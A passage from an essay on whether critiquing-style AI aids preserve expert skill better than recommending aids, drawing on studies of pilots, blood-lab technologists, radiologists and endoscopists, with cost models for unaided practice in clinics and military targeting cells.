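In step 5, the program could have displayed "probably a bakery". That would have saved her time but left her less to work out. The military setting is plausible, since Irandoust wrote the report as groundwork for a project on a critic for military courses of action.

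### Why critiquing might preserve skill

The argument has three premises:

1. The user produces a solution before she sees anything from the software.
2. She does this on every case, so she gets no less practice as the software improves.
3. The critique tells her about her errors while she still remembers her reasoning.

If people keep a skill by practising it and improve it by discovering their mistakes, someone who has worked with a critiquing aid should do at least as well without it as a colleague who never had an aid. She should also do better than one who has spent the same months checking recommendations.

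The first two premises describe the design, so they hold wherever people use the aid as intended. It seems reasonable that practice prevents some loss, although the results of Volz's slide-rule group suggest that practice without feedback may not be enough to improve.

The third premise is weaker because a critique is only the software's opinion and may be wrong. Similar uncertainty may explain why answering first didn't clearly help people learn in Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition quiz.

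How much a user learns from critiques also depends on the user's existing skill. In an invented example, a critiquing aid comments on 70% of unsound drafts and mistakenly on 10% of sound ones. Two analysts each submit 1,000 drafts.

| | Analyst whose drafts are 80% sound | Analyst whose drafts are 95% sound |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound drafts that the program criticises | 140 | 35 |
| Sound drafts that it criticises | 80 | 95 |
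| Share of criticised drafts that are unsound | 64% | 27% |
| Unsound drafts that pass without comment | 60 | 15 |

Almost three-quarters of the better analyst's drafts that the critiquing aid criticises are sound, so she may stop reading its comments, a problem known as alert fatigue. The weaker analyst gets more useful feedback, but about one in 13 of her drafts that pass without comment is unsound, and she may take the lack of comment as approval. A critiquing aid therefore seems likely to help an expert more by leaving her to do the work herself than by giving her feedback.

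### Identifying antibodies

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of help is a pilot study of 32 certified blood-laboratory technologists, who identify antibodies in patients' blood. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (2020, the date of the online edition) report it in *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*. One version of the software completed parts of the analysis when the technologist asked. The other monitored technologists as they did the analysis themselves and criticised their work. Technologists using the first version made 29% more errors than those using the second.

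That is encouraging for critiquing, but the figure is relative, so it doesn't show how common errors were with either design. The software also did only parts of the task, whereas a full recommending aid would have named the antibody.

Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, compared a critiquing system with no decision support. Technologists who had the system misdiagnosed significantly less often across four cases (*p* < 0.000005). This is strong evidence that critiques can prevent errors, but it doesn't show that technologists learned to avoid those errors, because the system was there to flag them. To test that, the researchers would have had to give both groups new cases without the system.

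### Planning a route around a storm

Software is most dangerous in cases its designers did not anticipate. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) describes the usual safeguard as keeping a person "in the loop" to apply their own expertise. An earlier experiment by the same researchers suggests that this safeguard works less well if the software proposes a solution first.

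Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to deal with bad weather on four simulated flights. The pilots had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. The researchers randomly assigned ten to each of three versions of a planning tool:

- With the sketching version, pilots chose a route point by point, and the computer calculated its fuel use and arrival time and recommended altitudes.
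- With the on-request version, they could also set limits, such as no turbulence, and ask for the shortest route that met them.
- The automatic version had all these functions and also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

Like a critiquing aid, the sketching version responded after the pilot proposed a route, but it was not a true critic because it didn't point out errors.

| Number of pilots out of 10 | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
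|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1: chose the computer's route, which was reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Flight 2: took a slower route to the south | 4 | At most 1 | 0 |
| Flight 3: chose the computer's eastern route, which was poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Flight 4: took the shorter route to the north | 5 | 5 | 7 |

On Flight 3, which tested the software's limits, the program treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested flying between two severe thunderstorms in Texas that could have merged. Four pilots with the automatic version chose this route, as did one of the 10 who sketched their own. This result is the most relevant to a case beyond the system's competence, but the groups were small. A rough test of four against one gives a *p* of about 0.3. Combining the two groups that could get suggestions, seven of 20 against one of 10, still gives about 0.2.

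The result from Flight 1 is firmer (*p* < 0.004) and helps explain how suggestions affected the pilots. Those who sketched had to decide where to go after each point. At one point, the shorter route ran close to the storm, and the close-up map led them to consider that the forecast might be wrong. Six of the ten who sketched chose a route farther from the storm. Most of the other pilots looked at the computer's route on the national map and decided it looked fine. The computer's route was reasonable, so nothing went wrong, but they had skipped the reasoning they needed on Flight 3.

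On Flight 3, nine of the pilots with automatic suggestions worked out alternatives on different sides of the storm in detail, compared with five of those who sketched. Several considered the better western route, rejected it because part of it had moderate turbulence, and accepted the computer's route by default. Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. A target developer could make the same mistake if she carefully tested the idea that a compound was a bakery, found one fact that didn't fit, and went back to the software's label without testing that label as carefully.

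Working without suggestions had drawbacks too. On Flight 2, headwinds made the southern routes about eight minutes longer and increased fuel use by about 3%. Three of the pilots who sketched never looked at the wind map. On Flight 3, one pilot went all the way around the storm and used 24% more fuel than necessary. The pilot who chose the poor eastern route had picked it leg by leg without comparing whole routes, and said afterwards that the western route was clearly better.

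A true critiquing aid might have prevented some of these errors. It could have displayed a comment about headwinds after a pilot sketched a southern route, and he could then have checked the winds and changed his own plan. Layton and colleagues suggest a similar warning when a route passes too close to a developing problem, but they didn't test it. They also didn't test what pilots could do without the tool. Each pilot spent about three hours in the study, half of it in training, so the results concern how people think with each design, not how much skill they retain.

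### Would people still do their best?

The main objection to critiquing is that people may rely on the critic to catch their mistakes. A radiologist who knows that a program will check her report has less reason to inspect every bone. She still reaches her own conclusion first, but with less care, and after a few months the shorter search could become a habit. Irandoust notes that a critic which compares the user's solution with its own may promote overconfidence in some fields.

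Users might search less thoroughly if they expect a critique to catch what they miss. The eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues makes this safety-net effect plausible, but its viewers saw boxes while they searched, whereas a critiquing aid shows nothing until the user has finished. To test for the effect, researchers could choose at random which images will be followed by a critique, tell radiologists before each image whether to expect one, and compare how thoroughly they search in the two cases.

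A hospital could also withhold the critique in a random fifth of cases and not tell the radiologist which ones until she has submitted her report. She would then have a reason to search carefully every time. A second radiologist could check the cases that got no critique.

People might also submit careless drafts on purpose. An analyst under pressure could write "rocket store" in every nomination and wait for the comments, which would turn the critiquing aid into a slow recommending one. Her unit could discourage this by assessing drafts as they stood before the critique.

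Those drafts also record what each person produced before the software responded, which a recommending aid can't provide. If the share of sound drafts falls from 85% to 75% over six months, a supervisor can see that something is wrong before an outage reveals it. But the drafts would not show whether people had lost ability, stopped trying or faced harder cases, so occasional tests without the critic would still be necessary.

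The extra time is harder to avoid. If an analyst needs an hour to draft a nomination, 1,000 nominations would fill 125 eight-hour shifts. A unit that uses software to process thousands of targets a day can't ask people to draft every nomination first. It could ask them to draft a sample, or to draft first in deliberate planning, where analysts already build full folders.

### When the critique contains the answer

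A critique that gives the answer, such as "this is a bakery", is still a recommendation, only given after the person has answered. The delay alone may not help much, since answering first didn't protect people from wrong advice in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues.

One remedy is for the program to first mark the part of the draft that needs another look, then name the evidence that doesn't fit, and show its own conclusion only if the analyst asks for it. But this works only if her reasoning and the program's have steps in common. Irandoust notes that when the two solutions differ fundamentally, a comparative critic can only state that its own solution achieves good results, and can't explain why the user's is worse. If the analyst reasoned from the armed group's supply system and the program classified buildings by their traffic, the program may have no step of hers to criticise.

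Even a late recommendation lets the analyst make one more attempt than an early one does, so it should do more for her generative skill. Its effect on her evaluative skill is less clear. She practices judging objections to her own work, which isn't the same as judging a folder someone else prepared. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that people who decide before they see an AI's output are anchored in their own decision when they interpret the output. An analyst who has just spent an hour on a draft may defend it against a valid criticism.

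### What a critic cannot check

Critics can work with partial knowledge of a field, which Irandoust counts as one of their strengths. JANUS, for example, could find bad kitchen arrangements without being able to identify every possible problem. But partial knowledge also limits how well a critic can preserve skill. A program can easily check that every claim in a target folder has a source, but it is much harder for it to check whether the analyst has understood how the rockets reach the armed group. If she learns only to write drafts that pass the checks, she could end up as brittle as the Patriot crews.

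The limitation matters less for an expert than for a trainee. Irandoust distinguishes critics from tutors, which teach new skills and need a nearly complete list of the errors a student can make. A critic is meant to remind an expert of something she already knows but failed to apply, and any learning is a by-product. A critic may therefore suit an experienced analyst at risk of deskilling better than a newcomer at risk of never-skilling.

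An experienced analyst also does the unchecked parts herself, as she would without an aid. But she may mistake a lack of comments from the program for approval of the whole draft. The program could reduce this risk by listing what it did not check, with notes such as "no assessment of why this target matters".

In some fields, there may be too little that a critiquing aid can check reliably. Irandoust reports that Rhein-Desel and Puppe considered critiquing not very promising for complex fields such as medical diagnosis, and thought this might be why critiquing aids never became widespread. Language models may change this, since nobody has to write their rules by hand. But they can produce fluent criticisms that are wrong, so the share of unjustified comments could matter more than the range of things they comment on.

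### Designs in between

Designers don't have to choose between an answer and a critique. Several other kinds of help leave more of the work to the user than a recommending aid does. For the analyst with the walled compound, they could look like this:

| Design | What she sees | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI as second reader | After she decides, whether the program's separate conclusion agrees with hers | Reach a conclusion, then find the reason for any disagreement |
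| Evidence for and against | For each explanation, the facts that support it and those that don't | Weigh the facts and decide |
| One case for each outcome | The best case for a rocket store and the best case for a bakery | Compare the two cases and decide |
| Reflective questions | "What would you expect to see here if this were a bakery?" | Find the evidence, weigh it and decide |
| Continuous support | Notes on anything unusual at the sites she watches, before anyone needs a target | Decide what matters and propose a target |

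The second reader is the closest to a critiquing aid. If it reports only that its reading differs from the radiologist's, it reveals very little about that reading, but the radiologist may spend a long time looking for a fracture that isn't there.

Presenting evidence on each side leaves the user some of the evaluating. But Holmberg and colleagues point out that in this design the user typically doesn't help produce the evidence. If the program also supplies the explanations, the analyst no longer has to think of the bakery herself, which may be the most important part of her skill. Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), in *Never tell me the odds*, study a related aid for doctors, which offers an explanation for each possible outcome instead of advice. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, likewise propose that AI should show clinicians what to consider instead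 of what to do.

Layton and colleagues had a similar idea for pilots, in which the computer would display the best route on each side of a storm and the pilot would choose. They expected having to choose would make pilots look at the important data. But they warned that pilots might fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one, or fail to notice that a displayed route was poor.

An aid that asks questions leaves the most work to the user. Holmberg and colleagues describe the Reflection Machine, a system that generates questions from the data and the user's own analysis. They expect such questions to keep people thinking, but their conceptual paper reports no experiment.

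In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested continuous support in a simulator. They divided 32 professional pilots among four versions of a tool for choosing another airport after something goes wrong. The first recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. The second gave continuous support, highlighting possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight so that pilots could plan ahead. It never recommended an airport. The third combined the two, and the fourth had no AI.

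Each pilot faced an engine failure, a passenger with a suspected heart attack, and the closure of the destination airport. During the engine failure, six pilots with continuous support came up with their own options, compared with two of those with only recommendations. These counts rely on what pilots said aloud, so they may be too low.

The airport closure tested the tool's limits because the tool recommended Hanover, the usual alternative to Hamburg, without accounting for the many other aircraft that would also divert there. With every version of the tool, most pilots came up with their own options, so recommendations don't always stop experts from thinking for themselves. Zhang and colleagues conclude that continuous support helped pilots think beyond the system's limits, and that adding recommendations to it led to faster decisions. Sometimes, though, the recommendations or other events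 disrupted this way of working.

Continuous support may preserve skill well, because pilots keep forming plans during ordinary flight instead of waiting for an emergency. But the highlights also replace some of the pilot's own searching, so a pilot who relies on them for years might get worse at spotting a problem in a raw weather report, just as an endoscopist might get worse at spotting polyps.

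### A trial that would settle the question

To find out whether critiquing preserves skill, researchers would have to let experts use each kind of aid for months and then test them without it. They could randomly assign experienced radiologists to read wrist X-rays with a program that shows its finding first, with one that critiques their reading, or with no AI. Both programs should use the same underlying model, so that any difference between them comes from the form of the help and not its accuracy.

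All the radiologists would take an unaided test before the trial and another on their first day without the aid six months later. The final test would need three parts:

- Familiar cases, of the kinds they read during the trial, would show whether they had kept their everyday skill.
- Unfamiliar cases, such as children's wrists or rare fractures, would show whether they could still reason about images that neither they nor the program had often seen.
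- Finished reports, some of them wrong, would measure evaluative skill.

A repeat test a month later would show whether any loss was temporary.

The pattern of results would distinguish between the arguments:

| Result on the unaided test | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Critique equals no AI, and both beat recommendations | Producing solutions preserves skill |
| Critique beats no AI | The critiques also teach |
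| Critique and recommendations both fall below no AI | People treat the critic as a safety net |
| Critique does well on familiar cases only | The critic trains only what it can check |
| All three are equal | Checking answers is enough practice, or six months is too short |

The trial would not need to be very large. Suppose scores out of 100 typically differ by 8 points between radiologists, and the first test predicts the second fairly well (a correlation of 0.7). With about 21 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 57 per group. Showing that critiquing does no harm at all would be harder. With 21 in each group, the confidence interval for the difference would extend about 3.5 points in either direction, so a modest loss would still be possible even if the trial found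 no difference.

Researchers should also keep every first report from the critique group. If these reports grew shorter or less accurate during the six months, that would suggest, even before the final test, that people were relying on the aid to catch their mistakes. A paid second reading would help show whether they had lost ability or were withholding effort.

A trial with target developers would need old files in which the truth about the target later emerged, including some where an opponent had tried to deceive the software. Researchers would have fewer experts to recruit and might lose many to new postings within six months, so several units would probably need to take part.

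## What else keeps the skill alive, and at what cost?

An employer can try to protect people's skill without changing the recommending aid. Staff can work without the aid some of the time, practise on simulators or old cases, take unaided tests, or learn the job before they start using the aid. Aviation regulators and endoscopists recommend most of these measures but rarely specify how much is enough. The evidence that any of them prevents skill loss is weak. When clinicians work unaided on real patients, those patients go without whatever benefit the aid provides.

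### Flying by hand on ordinary flights

Airlines have the longest experience with such policies. The FAA, the US regulator, warned in a 2013 safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, that pilots were making more errors when flying by hand. It encouraged airlines to let them practise when the workload was low. Following the alert was voluntary, and it didn't specify how much practice pilots should get.

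Auditors from the DOT Office of Inspector General later visited nine randomly selected airlines for *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016). Two of the nine discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers said its pilots rarely or never flew in them. Only two airlines analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. FAA officials estimated that automation did 90% of the flying, but they had no industry-wide data to check this and had not determined whether the alert had led to more hand-flying.

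More specifically, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) advises airlines to encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand "at least periodically", and perhaps whole flights, with the captain deciding when this is safe. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless they have a scientific basis. Avoiding quotas is reasonable when nobody knows the right number, but without a minimum it is hard to tell whether an airline has followed the advice. In October 2020 the FAA announced that it planned to survey airlines about their response, because it knew of no other source.

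The advice is still voluntary. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) largely repeats it, and *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union's regulator, EASA, isn't mandatory either. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports that 30% of 23 surveyed airlines admitted they knew little about how well their pilots fly by hand.

Some evidence suggests that hand-flying helps. In studies by Haslbeck and colleagues, pilots with more recent practice flew more precisely. But practice may not be enough, according to a test by Gillen of 30 experienced airline pilots, which the DOT Office of Inspector General describes. Although 80% of them said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet, the pilots' average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 against a required standard of 4. They had only basic instruments in the test, so if they normally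 used a flight director, they had been practising only part of the skill.

### Colonoscopy without the software

In their letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov called for periodic "AI-off sessions", in which trainees work without the software. Van de Sande and colleagues recommended unaided practice for endoscopists in general, in routine work or in simulation. Neither letter specifies how often unaided practice should happen or cites a trial of such sessions.

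Kopylov also helped Mori and colleagues write the official AI curriculum of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE), *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*. In its six statements, they ask endoscopists to have basic competence before using AI, to know about automation bias and not to rely exclusively on the software, but they do not ask for regular work without it. At least 90% of those who voted agreed with each statement. Mori and colleagues found too few prospective studies to grade the evidence, so the vote shows that experts find the statements sensible but not that following them preserves skill.

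The Polish study gives reason to doubt that AI-off sessions are enough to preserve skill. After the software arrived, the endoscopists studied by Budzyń and colleagues still did 648 of their 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies (47%) without it. A hospital that switched its software off for one working day a fortnight would do only 10% unaided. If the fall in adenoma detection was real and the software caused it, working unaided almost half the time did not prevent it.

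The fall may not have been real, and it might have been larger if the endoscopists had used the software every day. The unaided days may also have been poor practice for them. An ordinary colonoscopy gives an endoscopist little feedback, because nobody can tell her about an adenoma she never saw. And if she makes less effort when the software is off, more days without it will only add more low-effort examinations. A hospital that wants AI-off sessions to work probably has to do more than switch the software off. For example, it could have a colleague review the recordings afterwards and show her what she missed.

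### Practice on simulators and old cases

US airlines must use simulators to train pilots to fly several manoeuvres by hand, including slow flight, flight with unreliable airspeed readings, recovery from stalls, and full departures and arrivals. The DOT Office of Inspector General had earlier found that none of the nine airlines it examined specified how long pilots should spend on manual flying in the simulator, and one encouraged crews to use full automation there.

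The FAA warns that pilots know many compulsory exercises so well that their performance may not reflect their underlying skill. It suggests adding unexpected tasks, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without a flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. Casner and colleagues suspected a similar problem with the instrument failures that airlines have pilots rehearse.

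For a radiologist, the equivalent is a set of old X-rays whose diagnoses are known. Reading 20 a week without the program would take her 40 minutes at two minutes each, and she could then check her answers. The hospital could include children's wrists and rare fractures that she rarely reads alone, and no patient would lose anything. This seems better practice than an AI-off day, though it is untested as a protection against skill loss from AI. Archived cases suit colonoscopy less well, because an endoscopist who watches a recording can practise recognising adenomas but not steering the camera behind folds to find them.

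### Tests without the aid

Mori and colleagues recommend that hospitals monitor measures such as ADR before, during and after they introduce AI, and consider removing the AI if they see unwanted effects. They add that hospitals might need a "washout period" without the software to see clearly how it affects endoscopists. ADR measured with the software on can hide a loss of skill, so van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit aided and unaided work separately.

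An audit of ordinary colonoscopies can't realistically show whether one endoscopist's skill has declined. Bhuta, a doctor interviewed by The Hospitalist, said that his own adenoma detection rate (ADR) might vary by 8% or more by chance in a small set of procedures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in ADR from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need about 810 unaided colonoscopies from before the software was introduced and another 810 from after. An endoscopist who does 500 a year, one in 20 of them unaided, would need more than 30 years to complete the second set. Twenty endoscopists together would need about 20 months, so a hospital could realistically detect a decline in the group as a whole.

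Old cases make better tests because examiners can choose images that are hard to read, half of them abnormal, and give everyone the same ones, so differences between patients no longer matter. Examiners also have to make sure the aid is off. The FAA recommends regular evaluation of pilots' manual flying, but one pilot who conducted such evaluations told the DOT Office of Inspector General that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid mistakes.

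### Learning first, and limiting who uses the aid

The ESGE curriculum requires basic competence to keep trainees from relying on software before they can judge its output. Mori and colleagues acknowledge that no evidence directly supports this requirement. They also make no recommendation on whether trainees should be introduced to AI at the start of training or only after learning the basics. Airbus announced in 2014 that pilots learning to fly its A350 would fly by hand in their first simulator session, before using the automation.

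Learning a skill before using an aid should protect against never-skilling, but it can't be expected to prevent deskilling. Volz's students had all mastered the slide rule before her experiment began, but their scores still fell. The Polish endoscopists had learned their trade decades before the software existed.

A hospital could also give the aid only to the people it helps most. In the Norwegian study, only the less experienced endoscopists found more polyps with the software. Restricting it to them would therefore have sacrificed no measurable benefit and spared the experts any risk of dependence. But the people who gain most also have the most left to learn. The curriculum partly conflicts with this approach, since it would keep the software from complete beginners. The Polish trainees who later did well without AI offer some reassurance, although there were only three of them.

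### What AI-off sessions cost

The Polish group found 0.54 adenomas per colonoscopy before the software arrived. If endoscopists find that many unaided and the software raises the number by 20%, to 0.648, they miss an average of 0.108 more adenomas in each colonoscopy they do without it. The total missed depends on how many colonoscopies the hospital sets aside to be done unaided.

| Share of colonoscopies done without AI | Extra adenomas missed per 1,000 colonoscopies if AI adds 20% | If AI adds 10% |
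|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 3 |
| 10% | 11 | 5 |
| 20% | 22 | 11 |
| 47%, as in Poland | 51 | 25 |

Most of these adenomas would be small and would never become cancer, so the harm to patients is much less than the counts suggest.

The true benefit might also be close to zero. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues point out that many observational studies found no improvement with AI, although several randomised trials found one. Mori and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of non-randomised studies that also found none. If the software doesn't help in ordinary practice, patients lose nothing in AI-off sessions, but there is also little reason to have the software.

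In the Montreal study of alert fatigue, the software raised detection in an endoscopist's first three procedures of the day but not in later ones. If other hospitals found the same, they could have endoscopists practise without the software in the afternoon with almost no harm to patients, though a tired endoscopist may not benefit much from the practice.

### The case for accepting some loss

Bhuta told The Hospitalist that machines that take over human skills have "de-skilled" us in thousands of small ways and that society has mostly benefited. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI with calculators and autopilots, and argue that health services should decide which tasks to hand over where there is robust evidence that AI improves outcomes or efficiency.

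The argument is strongest when it counts patients instead of skills. A weaker unaided endoscopist does harm only when she has to work unaided. If that seldom happens, protecting her skill could cost more adenomas than losing it. Unaided practice is worthwhile only if

p × h × r > s × b

Here p is the share of cases in which the aid fails, h is the extra harm weakened skill causes in each of those cases, and r is the share of that harm practice prevents. On the other side, s is the share of cases set aside for practice, and b is the benefit lost in each.

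Suppose the software is down for 1% of colonoscopies, increases the number of adenomas found by 20% when it works, and that the drop in Poland from 0.54 to 0.43 adenomas per procedure was entirely due to lost skill. Suppose also that doing one colonoscopy in 20 unaided would prevent all of that loss, which is optimistic given what happened in Poland.

| Policy | Adenomas found per 1,000 colonoscopies |
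|---|---|
| Never use the software | 540 |
| Use it whenever it works, and accept the loss of skill | 646 |
| Use it, but do 5% of colonoscopies unaided to prevent the loss | 642 |

Practice saves about 1 adenoma per 1,000 colonoscopies during outages and costs about 5. On these assumptions, the hospital should accept the loss.

But the result depends on the assumption that skill matters only during outages. CADe misses some adenomas even while it is running, so an endoscopist who searches less carefully may find fewer with it on too. A fall of less than 1% in what she finds with CADe would be enough to make the practice worthwhile, again if practice prevented the fall. The low detection rate with CADe in Poland makes such a fall conceivable, although a change in the patients could also explain the low rate.

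The comparison with calculators is weak for the same reason, since calculators hardly ever make mistakes. Bhuta himself has reservations about AI, because no earlier machine could weaken "our attention, our creativity, and our reason". People also need these abilities to notice when an aid makes a mistake.

### A clinic and a targeting cell

The same inequality can favour accepting skill loss in a clinic but preventing it in a targeting cell, the team that prepares targets for a commander. One reason is that software failures in a clinic are mostly unrelated to how urgent the work is, so multiplying the average chance of failure by the average harm gives a roughly correct estimate of the expected harm. In a targeting cell, an enemy may attack the network or deceive the software just when mistakes would do the most harm.

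In an invented example, a cell of analysts has 95 quiet weeks in every 100 and is under attack in the other 5. Its software is down in 1% of quiet weeks and 40% of attack weeks. When the software is down, the analysts' weakened skill causes 1 unit of harm in a quiet week and 20 in an attack week. Multiplying the averages (2.95% and 1.95 units) gives an expected harm of about 0.06 units a week. Calculating the harm separately for quiet and attack weeks gives 0.41, about seven times as much.

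Practice also disrupts the cell's work less than a hospital's. An analyst who spends half a day a week building target folders from old cases loses 10% of her working time, but she can do most of this practice in quiet weeks, whereas a hospital has patients every week. However, the cell may run short of old cases in which the truth later emerged, and practice without known answers might teach her little.

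Polyp detection and military targeting also differ in who bears the harm of a mistake. Patients as a group benefit from polyp-detection software and bear the risk of weaker endoscopists, so it makes sense to weigh that benefit against that risk. In targeting, the commander gains speed, while the people inside a bakery mistaken for a target bear the harm. More accurate software could protect them too, and accepting some loss of skill might then be in their interest, but a calculation that counts only targets processed leaves out their interests.

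A clinic can estimate most of these quantities from its own records, but a targeting cell doesn't know how many of its past identifications were wrong, so it can't calculate h from its ordinary work. It would first have to test its analysts, with the software off, on old cases where the answer is known.
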